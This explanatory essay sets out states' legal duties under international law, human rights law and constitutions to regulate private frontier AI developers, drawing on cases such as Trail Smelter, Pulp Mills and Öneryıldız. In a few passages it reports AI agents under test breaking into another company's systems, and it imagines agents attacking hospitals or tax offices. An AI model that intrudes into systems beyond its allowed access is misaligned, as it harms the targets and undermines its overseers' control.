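# What states owe in regulating private frontier AI developers, and how knowledge and capacity set the measure

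## Frontier AI developers and the idea of a duty to regulate

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Statutes define the category differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. Governments did not build these models and mostly do not run them, but they have legal authority over the companies that do. International and domestic law sometimes require states to use that authority, so a state that fails to act while a private company endangers others may itself break the law. A duty to regulate is an obligation to make, apply and enforce rules for private conduct. How much the duty requires depends largely on what the state knows about the danger and what it can do about it.

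### Who builds frontier models, and where

The three big US laboratories all released new flagship models between 9 and 17 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's list based on vendors' announcements, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, the first of three Google Gemini 4 models on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on the 16th. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly round-up by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reported new models from Zhipu and Baidu.

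The same two countries led in 2025 as a whole. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from the Stanford University institute HAI, reports 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI produced 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford HAI also published higher figures, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because the database behind the count keeps growing. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or citations, and links a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. The count therefore overstates how many countries have a frontier developer.

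Computing power is distributed similarly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, put the US share of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters at 75% and China's at 15%. The gap in model quality is much smaller. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led its top Chinese rival by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Rules in only one of the two countries would not cover a good part of the frontier.

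A developer's home state is the state under whose law it is incorporated or where it does its main work. The United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China is the home state of Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu. A developer can have more than one home state. Google is a US company, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. A market state is one where people buy or use a developer's models but the developer does not build them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between frontier and non-frontier states.

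Most countries are only market states. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises a November brief in which the UN Panel argued that such countries can still use foreign systems, adapt openly available models or build smaller ones of their own. But the Panel had also warned in July that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

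"Private" here means non-state, so the term still covers Anthropic, which completed a stock listing in November 2026, at $83 a share according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI sorted by sector for 2025, industry alone produced 87 and academia produced one.

The same companies hold most of the relevant information. Some laws compel disclosure, but the Panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the evaluations of their own models. In aviation and pharmaceuticals, by contrast, independent assessors run standardised tests. Outsiders also have less information than they once did. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 models came without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time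 of several of their largest models.

Private companies also control the models they develop. They decide what data to train on, which safeguards to add, and when and to whom to release a model. The November flagships on TecAdmin's list are all closed, meaning that customers use them through an interface and cannot download them, so the developer can restrict or withdraw access. A government that wants a dangerous capability removed from such a model has to get the developer to remove it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it gives up most of this control, but no government gains it.

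### Power, duty, promise and moral claim

People say that governments "must" regulate AI and mean at least four different things by it.

- A power to regulate is legal authority that a government may use or leave unused. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*.
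- A legal duty to regulate removes the choice, and a government that does nothing is in breach. Under the European Union's AI Act each member state must designate authorities to supervise the market for AI systems, and a member state that designates none breaks EU law.
- A political promise is a public commitment that no court will enforce. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow the pace of development, according to a commentary on Mondaq.
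- A moral claim is a reason why a government should act, whatever the law requires. "Do not wait" was the message of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, to governments when the Panel's report came out in July, as UN News (2026) reported.

A state's power to regulate a frontier AI developer does not by itself create a duty to do so, though the two are easily confused. Washington's June directive shows that a home state can cut off access to a frontier model within its reach, but not that the United States had to do so or owed anyone the protection. An argument for a duty must also rest on a treaty, a rule of customary law (law that arises from what states do in the belief that they are bound to do it), a constitution or a statute.

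Promises and moral claims can acquire legal weight later, as when a parliament writes a promise into a statute or a warning becomes evidence of what a government had heard. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that governments treat frontier models much like aircraft, with compulsory tests before deployment and authority to block models that fail. His proposal did not give any government a duty, but a government that later pleaded ignorance of the risks would have to explain how it had assessed such warnings.

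### Who owes the duty, and to whom

The state as a whole owes the duty. Under the general rules in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, the legislature, the executive, the courts and the authorities of a province or a US state all count as organs of the one state. If the United States owed another country some supervision of a developer, Congress's failure to pass a law would not excuse it. Equally, California's statute on frontier models would count in the United States' favour, even though, as CSIS notes, the federal government has opposed such laws.

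Other states are the first possible beneficiaries of a duty to regulate. The preamble to the Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) recalls that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". In essence, no state may let its territory become a source of serious harm to its neighbours, and a breach gives the injured state a claim. AI fits this pattern at least in outline, because access over the internet can expose every country to harm. Trager and colleagues gave the examples of fraudulent emails written with AI's help, which can target people in any country, and of a pathogen designed with AI and released far from where it was designed. After AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the UN Panel warned in *Key Risk Factors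 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national boundaries.

A state also owes duties to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. These duties come from human rights treaties and national constitutions, and a person may be able to sue her government for failing to protect her. A market state owes these duties as much as a home state does. Kenya, for example, owes people in Kenya protection from a model trained in California.

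Their claim to protection from the United States is much more doubtful. Human rights treaties mostly tie a state's duties to its jurisdiction, and courts disagree about how far that extends beyond the border. A person abroad will often have to rely on her own government to raise the matter with the developer's home state. This is awkward for frontier AI, because the government with the most control over the developer may owe her the least.

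### A factory on a river

Suppose a privately owned factory lets solvent run into a river, and the solvent flows across the border and poisons a town's wells. Did the upstream state poison the wells?

Attribution means treating conduct as the state's own, and a private company's conduct is not, as such, conduct of the state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the exceptions relevant to companies apply where the state has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority, where the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and where the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Setting up a company or owning shares in it is not enough by itself. The same rules would apply to a frontier developer. Training a model and selling it commercially would be the company's own conduct, while an operation it carries out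 on a defence ministry's instructions might be attributed to the state.

The upstream state may still be responsible for its own failure to regulate. Perhaps its officials licensed the factory without conditions, never inspected it and ignored the town's complaints. Those are the state's own omissions, and under the articles an omission can be a wrongful act. The company is then liable for the poisoning under domestic law, and the state is responsible for failing to regulate. People often confuse these two kinds of responsibility when they ask whether a government is "responsible for" what an AI company did. Showing that the government did not direct the company rules out attribution, but it does not answer the complaint that the government failed to regulate.

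Suppose the state had licensed the factory carefully, inspected it every quarter and ordered a treatment plant, but a sound valve failed and the solvent still poisoned the wells. Under an obligation of result, such as a treaty banning any solvent from crossing the border, the state would be in breach despite these efforts. Under an obligation of conduct, it would have met its duty by making the required effort, even though the harm occurred. The Commission's prevention articles impose an obligation of conduct. They require the state to take all appropriate measures, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The required standard of care, called due diligence, is one of reasonable efforts.

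If the state makes no effort to prevent harm and, by luck, the solvent never reaches the river, the state has not breached its obligation to prevent the pollution. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles on responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. It can breach more specific duties, such as a duty to require authorisation or to assess a risk beforehand, as soon as it fails to perform them, even if no harm follows. These specific duties may be more useful for AI, where the worry is often about a rare and very large accident, because a claim that arises only after the accident comes too late to prevent it.

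### Knowledge and capacity

What counts as "reasonable efforts" depends on who is making them and in what circumstances. More can be expected of an official who has read three reports of solvent in the water than of one who has read none, and of a country with a hundred inspectors than of one with two. The main variables are therefore knowledge and capacity, and each can be assessed for both the state and the developer.

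| | The state | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What do state organs in fact know about the risk, and what ought they to have found out? | What does the developer know about its models, and what would proper testing have revealed? |
| Capacity | Does the state have the legal authority, practical influence, expertise and money to prevent the harm? | Does the developer have technical control over its models, and the means to assess and reduce their risks? |

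A state's knowledge and capacity affect how much international law and human rights law demand of it. A developer's knowledge and capacity matter mainly when a government writes its rules, because a statute's requirements have to match what the company can find out and do. Each side's knowledge and capacity also affect the other's. A government that requires developers to report test results and accidents increases its own knowledge, and it can then be blamed for ignoring what it receives.

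In an earlier United Nations draft of the commentary on the prevention articles, the duty of diligence was "all the more required" as understanding of hazardous activities grew. But a state's knowledge can grow without a matching growth in its capacity to regulate. The Panel's July report went to all 193 UN member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), so every government now has the same general warning. Yet the Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

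Even the richest home state, the United States, invests far less in AI than its private sector does. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports about $20.4 billion in US public investment in AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion in US private investment in 2025 alone. The public figure includes all kinds of contracts and grants, so it is only a rough guide to what the government could spend on supervision.

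Capacity includes legal power as well as expertise. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has well-regarded evaluators, but developers submit models to it voluntarily. In 2026 Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Mondaq described as a first for a major model. The institute had the expertise to test the model but no legal power to require its submission. Parliament could grant that power by statute, and a state that lacks only a law it could pass has a much weaker excuse than one that lacks the money and the specialists.

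## The duty to prevent harm to other states

From the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and the tribunal's 1941 award became the starting point for a customary duty to prevent harm to other states. Later decisions made clear that the duty includes regulating private companies. Most of this law concerns pollution, and states disagree about how far it covers harm done through computers.

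### From smelter fumes to pulp mills

The Trail tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or "permit the use of its territory", in a way that injures another state by fumes, at least where the harm is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The word "permit" matters for private industry because Canada did not run the smelter, yet the tribunal concluded that the Canadian government had a duty to see that the smelter complied. The tribunal knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so it borrowed from US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between US states. The climate opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, later called the award the first recognition of a duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025).

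The underlying idea is older and extends beyond pollution. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, traced it to the Alabama Claims arbitration of 1872, which concerned Britain's duties as a neutral in the American Civil War. A private British shipyard had built a warship for the Confederacy, and Britain had failed to stop it from sailing.

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, inferring that it knew of the minefield and finding that it had not warned the ships. The Court held that every state has a duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's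 disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

In Pulp Mills (2010), the ICJ explained how a government should supervise a company from day to day, which Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel had not done. The case arose after Uruguay authorised two foreign-owned mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including the monitoring of private operators. A state with a good statute but no inspectors would therefore fall short. The Court also treated an environmental impact assessment as part of due diligence where an industrial project may cause serious harm across a border.

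Argentina won only part of its case. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and notify under a treaty between the two countries, but did not find that the mill had polluted the river in breach of that treaty.

### The procedure in the 2001 articles

The International Law Commission had already set out a procedure in its 2001 articles on prevention. It built partly on the Rio Declaration of 1992, which, as the United Nations recounts, called for early notice of activities with serious effects across borders, in the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. For such an activity, the state has to take these steps:

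1. It requires the operator to obtain authorisation in advance. This applies to new activities, to major changes and to activities already under way. If the operator breaks the conditions, the state must act, and may have to withdraw the authorisation.
2. It bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm across the border.
3. If the assessment shows a risk, it notifies the states likely to suffer the harm, sends them the available technical information and waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
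4. It consults them about preventive measures. They have no veto, but the state must take their interests into account if it goes ahead.

The state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets. An AI developer's government would probably invoke this exception often.

The articles define risk to include a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, included the same two kinds of risk in an August 2025 resolution on the environment beyond national borders. This definition matters for AI because the worst accidents people fear may each be unlikely.

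The 2001 articles are not a treaty and bind states only to the extent that they reflect customary international law. They are also designed for a small number of identifiable neighbours. A frontier model that anyone can use over the internet could affect almost every country, so a home state applying their notification procedure literally would have to notify nearly all of them and then wait months. A workable version for AI would probably need general assessments and a shared channel for notices.

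### The climate opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ answered the UN General Assembly's questions about states' duties on climate change. It held that the duty of prevention covers diffuse global processes as well as direct harm across a border, such as fumes from a single smelter. Some governments had argued that it covers only direct cross-border harm. The Court also held that a risk of significant harm may arise from the combined effect of many acts by states and private actors, even if nobody can work out each state's share.

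The Court described the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate as "stringent". It relied on two features of climate change: the best available science has established the risk beyond dispute, and the risk is urgent and affects every state. More generally, the more probable and serious the possible harm, the more a state has to do. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, counted seven elements that determine what a state must do in a given case:

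- appropriate measures, meaning a national system of laws, procedures and enforcement that the state keeps working;
- scientific and technological information, which the state has to seek out actively;
- relevant international rules and standards, including non-binding ones;
- the state's own capabilities, so that a richer state generally owes more;
- precaution, so that uncertainty is no excuse for delay;
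- assessment of the risks;
- notification and consultation of other states, where the risk calls for it.

The Court said that a state's rules must govern the conduct of private as well as public operators, and that the state must monitor and enforce them. Some governments had objected that emissions by private companies are not attributable to a state. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that the question of attribution does not arise, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate. For example, a state may be responsible if it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Paragraph 427 lists other conduct that may put a state in breach, including granting exploration licences and subsidies for fossil fuels.

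The Court added that a state can be responsible even if its wrongful act caused no damage, although a state seeking compensation must prove causation. This seems hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. One way to do so is to treat the failure to regulate as a breach of a separate duty, as in Pulp Mills.

The opinion is advisory and does not bind any state, but it was unanimous, and advisory opinions often clarify law that is already binding. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, called the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". She also pointed out that customary duties bind states outside the relevant treaties, so the United States still has them after leaving the Paris Agreement. Similarly, a home state could not escape a customary duty simply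 by staying out of AI treaties.

The Court gave little detail on what the regulation should contain. Harro van Asselt, a professor of climate law, criticized this in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) and noted that the Court did not discuss whether a state must regulate its companies' conduct abroad. Ridings, who leads the Commission's current study of due diligence, observed that the Court did not explain what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

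### Whether the duty covers more than the environment

A lawyer who wants to apply this law to a frontier AI developer has to establish four premises:

- Custom requires states to prevent serious harm to other states in general, and not only harm to the environment.
- The harm that frontier AI may cause is of a kind that the rule covers.
- The harm comes from the home state's territory, or from an activity under its jurisdiction or control.
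- The home state can foresee the harm.

If all four hold, the rest of the argument is fairly easy, because Pulp Mills and the climate opinion leave little doubt that due diligence includes regulating private companies.

Corfu Channel is the best authority for a general duty because it concerned naval mines, not environmental harm. The ICJ noted in its climate opinion that it had derived the environmental duty from the broader no-harm principle in Corfu Channel. The Trail arbitrators also extended existing law by analogy when they faced a new kind of harm. Foster saw signs that due diligence is becoming a general regulatory standard, because the Court connected it with obligations of conduct in general.

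However, the Court's conclusions about prevention all concern the environment. The duty stated in Corfu Channel also concerns acts contrary to other states' rights, and harm does not always violate a right. If an AI system developed in one country puts a foreign company out of business through ordinary competition, the harm may be large without violating any state's rights. Ridings herself has asked which rights trigger the duty. The abstract of her lecture at LCIL, Cambridge University's centre for international law, leaves open whether the Court has pointed towards a general duty not to harm other states' interests or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to other duties.

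In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, suggests a way to separate the concepts. He treats the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its environmental version, which has its own threshold of significant harm and requires an impact assessment. Due diligence, in his framework, is the standard for judging whether a state has complied.

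On this view, the no-harm rule could apply to AI without the procedures of environmental law. A home state would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but an injured state could not assume that the duty to assess and notify applied in the same form. Oyarzábal also warned the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for all other fields. The International Law Association had earlier abandoned its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method for comparing fields. The Commission has only begun its work. In May, the United Nations' official guide, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), listed the project's outcome as "work in progress".

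### The dispute over cyberspace

Cyber operations are the closest test of whether states accept the duty for digital harm, and states have argued about them for more than a decade. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats due diligence as binding. Under its rule, a state must not let others use its territory or the cyber infrastructure under its control for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. It must take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The manual does not impose a general duty to monitor networks or prevent attacks.

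Several governments, including Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France, also regard the rule as binding. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, a summary of a UN session, reports that all EU member states have backed a declaration on international law in cyberspace that covers due diligence. Such a declaration is evidence of what states believe the law to be, but not of what they do.

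The United States and the United Kingdom, both home states of frontier developers, doubt that the rule exists. In 2021 the United States declared that it had not identified the state practice and legal belief needed to support a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom said the same year that states' description of the rule as a non-binding norm suggested there was not yet enough practice to establish custom. UN documents give them some support. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, by a later working group open to all member states, again called the agreed cyber norms voluntary and non-binding. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also discusses differences between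 European and Chinese views, so the doubts extend beyond Western governments.

Antonio Coco and Talita Dias, two international lawyers, argued in 2021 that states do not need to agree on a special cyber rule. They described four overlapping sets of protective duties: the Corfu Channel principle, the no-harm principle, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. These duties are not limited to particular technologies, so a state that rejects "cyber due diligence" may still have to act under one of them. The approach is attractive for AI because states would not have to wait for a customary rule about AI to form. Its weakness is that the first two duties must still be general rules covering every kind of activity, and the doubting states deny that they are. A government could accept a duty for mines and smelters but deny that states have accepted one for software.

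A state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming may be exempt from the rule once it exists. If a cyber rule emerged from European and Latin American practice, the United States might cite its opposition to claim this exemption. The claim would be much weaker if the duty has always been general, as Coco and Dias maintain.

Even a binding cyber rule might not require a state to regulate developers before harm occurs. Under the UN experts' 2021 report, as UNIDIR summarises it, a state has the relevant knowledge when it is aware of a wrongful operation or has been notified of one in good faith. It is then expected to take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and stop the operation, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. If a foreign government reported that an AI agent in California was attacking its tax office, a binding rule of this kind would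 require the United States to do something about the agent, but not necessarily to have required tests before the developer switched it on. The preventive duty in the environmental cases is a stronger basis for requiring such tests.

The norm's wording also fits AI poorly. It refers to internationally wrongful acts, which usually only states can commit. If a private company's agent accidentally breaks into a foreign system, the company may have broken domestic law, but the intrusion itself may not be a wrongful act by any state. The Tallinn formula handles this case better because it is based on the effect on another state.

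### Harm through "physical consequences"

The Commission's 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". In its commentary, the Commission explained that it wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policy. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that somebody will later use the weapons in a war.

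Suppose an AI agent on a US developer's servers breaks into the computers of a hospital abroad. If it only copies patients' records, the harm is hard to call physical. If it shuts down ventilators and patients die, the harm is physical, and the articles cover harm to persons and property as well as to the environment. It remains doubtful whether running the agent is a physical activity. Relying on the physical servers and cables would make the limit meaningless, because every online business uses such equipment. A better argument is probably that the agent acts on outside systems by itself, so the danger comes from running it and not from somebody's later decision to misuse it.

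The release of a model's weights fits less well. The harm comes only when someone downloads the model and uses it, perhaps in a third country. This is close to the Commission's example of weapons that someone may later use in a war.

An AI-assisted pathogen would clearly have physical consequences, and their possible scale would satisfy the test of disastrous harm at low probability. Connecting that harm to the developer's activity is harder. A model may supply instructions, but a person has to make and release the organism, and the state where that person works has the more obvious duty to stop them.

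The ICJ's climate opinion is a partial answer. The Court treated the licensing of fossil fuel exploration as a possible breach, although customers burn the fuel later and often elsewhere. It also held that an impact assessment should cover a project's possible downstream effects. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland read this to include the burning of the fuel in other countries, as Völkerrechtsblog notes. A home state could similarly have to consider what foreign users will do with a model it allows a company to sell. The analogy is weaker for pathogen design, because that is a rare abuse of a general-purpose model, while burning is the intended use of fossil fuel. It is stronger where misuse is common and predictable, as with fraud. The Court's point about cumulative effects also helps there, because many small frauds can add up to significant harm.

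The Commission limited the articles to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences in order to keep its subject manageable. Corfu Channel contains no such limit, so custom may cover other harm too. But a lawyer who relies on custom outside the articles cannot also rely on the articles' specific steps of authorisation, assessment and notice.

### Territory, foresight and the standard for AI

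The territorial link is straightforward when a US company runs a closed model on servers in the United States. It is less clear when the company rents computing power abroad or when copies of the model are already in other countries. The ICJ's formula covers activities within a state's "jurisdiction or control", which might include a parent company's decisions, but the Court did not decide whether the duty covers conduct abroad. The state that hosts the servers may also have a duty. Oyarzábal noted that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence is poorly suited to cyberspace and asked the Commission to consider whether the duty depends on territory at all.

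Some writers have begun to apply the law to AI directly. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, researchers at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, concluded that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. In their view, this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states. They also saw a problem, since states usually answer for foreseeable harm and agents may behave unpredictably.

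The difficulty of foreseeing harm is real but easy to overstate. A regulator can foresee that some AI agents with network access will break into systems, even if it doesn't know which agent will do it or when, just as aviation authorities do not have to predict a particular crash before they require inspections. The objection is stronger where the type of harm is new, or where only the developer had signs of it.

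*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a new global system of accountability and compensation for cross-border AI harm, and stresses that rivalry between states hinders the cooperation this system would need. The system could compensate victims even if states had not settled every dispute about customary international law, but states would have to agree to create it.

If the duty applies to frontier AI, the climate standard would not automatically apply with it. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, listed the factors that make due diligence vary, including the state's knowledge and capacity, its control over the source, the degree of risk and the severity of the harm. Severity supports a demanding standard for the most capable models. The evidence supports one less strongly, because the ICJ called the climate standard stringent after decades of assessments by the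 UN's climate panel, while the UN's AI panel published its first report only in 2026. Climate treaties also help to define what diligence requires, because the Court held that full compliance with them suggests substantial compliance with the customary duty. A court judging a state's supervision of an AI developer would have no comparable set of treaties and would have to rely more on general factors, such as whether the state had rules, enforced them and paid attention to the technical standards of the day.

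## Duties owed to people under human rights law and national constitutions

Human rights law and some national constitutions let an individual complain that a state failed to regulate a dangerous company. Under the duties states owe each other, only a government can bring the claim, and it may prefer not to. The European Court of Human Rights has set out in some detail the rules a state must make for dangerous activities. The United States, the home state of most leading frontier developers, has much less law of this kind.

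### How a duty on states reaches companies

The main human rights treaties bind the states that join them, and a company cannot join. Suppose an AI product injures a woman in France. She may be able to sue the company in a French court under ordinary liability law, but she cannot bring a complaint against it at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. She can argue there that France should have protected her from the company.

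A state's duty to protect people, including from private parties, is called a positive obligation, and it follows from the wording of human rights treaties. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must "secure" the listed rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on rights such as life and fair trial, requires states to "respect and to ensure" the rights it lists. A government respects the right to life by not killing people unlawfully, but to ensure that right it must also protect people from individuals and companies that might kill them.

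A state can fail in its duty by not providing a law. In X and Y v. Netherlands (1985), a man had sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability. Dutch law required the victim to file the criminal complaint herself, which she could not do, and did not let her father file it for her. The Strasbourg court held that this gap in the law breached the girl's right to respect for private life.

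K.U. v. Finland (2008) is closer to AI because it concerned a technology that the law had not kept up with. In 1999 somebody posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify who had posted it. Finland pointed out that its legislation dated from the early years of the internet, but the court answered that the danger was already well known by 1999 and that the legislature had had time to act. A person targeted with sexual deepfakes could make a similar argument against a state with no workable law on them.

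A few constitutions bind companies directly. Kenya's 2010 constitution applies its bill of rights to "all persons" as well as to state organs. In most countries, however, a person who wants to use human rights law against an AI developer has to go through the state.

### Two duties to protect life

In 1988 a former London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed months of warning signs. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state's duty to protect life requires effective criminal law and the machinery to enforce it. In some circumstances, the authorities must also take practical measures to protect a particular person.

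This second, operational duty arises when the authorities know or ought to know of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people. They breach it if they fail to take measures within their powers that could reasonably be expected of them. The family lost this part of the case because the court found no point at which the police should have recognised such a risk.

The operational duty could apply to AI in individual cases. If a developer told the police that a user had asked its model for help killing a named neighbour, the police might have to act. The duty is less useful for deciding whether a state must regulate the developer, because nobody can name the future victims of an AI-assisted pathogen or an attack on a hospital's computers.

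A general duty to regulate dangerous activities fills this gap. It grew out of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993 that buried nearby slum dwellings and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. Turkish courts gave two mayors only suspended fines of less than ten euros each. In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), a case brought by a man who lost nine relatives, the Strasbourg court found that Turkey had breached the right to life both by failing to prevent the deaths and by responding weakly afterwards.

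The court held that a state must put in place a legal and administrative framework that effectively deters threats to life. Rules for a dangerous activity must suit its special features, especially the level of risk to human life. They must govern how the activity is licensed, set up, operated, secured and supervised, and must compel everyone concerned to take practical safety measures. The court also stressed the public's right to information and required procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and mistakes by those responsible.

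The table compares these requirements with an example from a waste tip and a possible equivalent for frontier AI. The right-hand column is an analogy and not case law.

| The rules must cover | At a waste tip | For a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and setting up | A permit that depends on a safe site | Approval before training or releasing the riskiest models |
| Operation | Controls on gas and on the waste accepted | Required safeguards while the model is in use |
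| Security | Fences and fire protection | Protection of model weights against theft, and containment of agents under test |
| Supervision | Regular inspection | Tests by an authority with access to the model |
| Public information | Warnings to people living nearby | Published findings about serious risks |
| Finding shortcomings | Investigation of explosions and leaks | Incident reports and independent investigation |

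Istanbul's city council was responsible for the tip, so the case did not directly concern a private company. But the court said the duty applies to any activity, "whether public or not", in which the right to life may be at stake. It confirmed this in Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy (2025), where private parties, often criminal groups, had dumped and burned waste around Naples for decades. Italy breached the right to life by failing to deal with the danger diligently.

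A developer might distinguish a language model from a heap of rubbish full of methane because people use the model mostly for harmless work. This difference affects how much regulation the duty requires more than whether the duty exists. A state could justify light rules for a model that drafts letters but would need stricter ones for a model that can guide an attack on a hospital's network. It is harder to say how far the duty extends to the risk of human extinction, because experts dispute its likelihood and no court can assess it from past accidents.

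Budayeva and Others v. Russia (2008) extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, after the authorities had failed to repair damaged defences or set up the observation posts that specialists had requested. The court found a breach of the right to life. It accepted complaints from survivors as well as from a widow, so the right can apply even when the person survives.

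The court also said that states have more freedom to choose their measures and priorities when a hazard is beyond human control, such as a mudslide, than when people create it. People create frontier AI, as they did the rubbish tip, so states have less of this freedom in regulating it. They also have more control over it, since they can refuse to let a company release a model.

### The UN's version of the duty

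General Comment 36 (2018) applies similar reasoning beyond Europe. In it, the Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets the right to life. A state must use due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and entities whose conduct is not attributable to it. It must take reasonable measures but is not required to bear a disproportionate burden.

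Under the comment, a state may violate the right to life even if the threat never kills anyone, so a complaint about frontier AI could be brought over missing safeguards before any disaster occurs. General comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice has said it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight.

The *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* deal with companies more directly. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Their three pillars are the state's duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, the responsibility of businesses to respect human rights, and access to remedies for victims.

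The first pillar restates and explains states' existing duties. States have to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse through policies, legislation, regulation and the courts. They should also enforce the relevant laws, check periodically whether those laws are adequate and fill any gaps. A state that last reviewed its product safety law before AI agents existed would have trouble showing that it had followed this advice.

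Under the second pillar, a company should carry out its own human rights due diligence by looking for the harm it may cause, acting on what it finds and reporting the results. This is a standard of conduct, not a treaty obligation, so a developer can ignore it without breaking international law, though a government can make it binding by statute.

The UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied the Guiding Principles to AI procurement and deployment in a 2025 report. The report concerns governments and businesses that buy AI systems more than the companies that train them. It is still relevant to developers because a government can require safeguards through its contracts as well as its statutes.

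### People outside the state's territory

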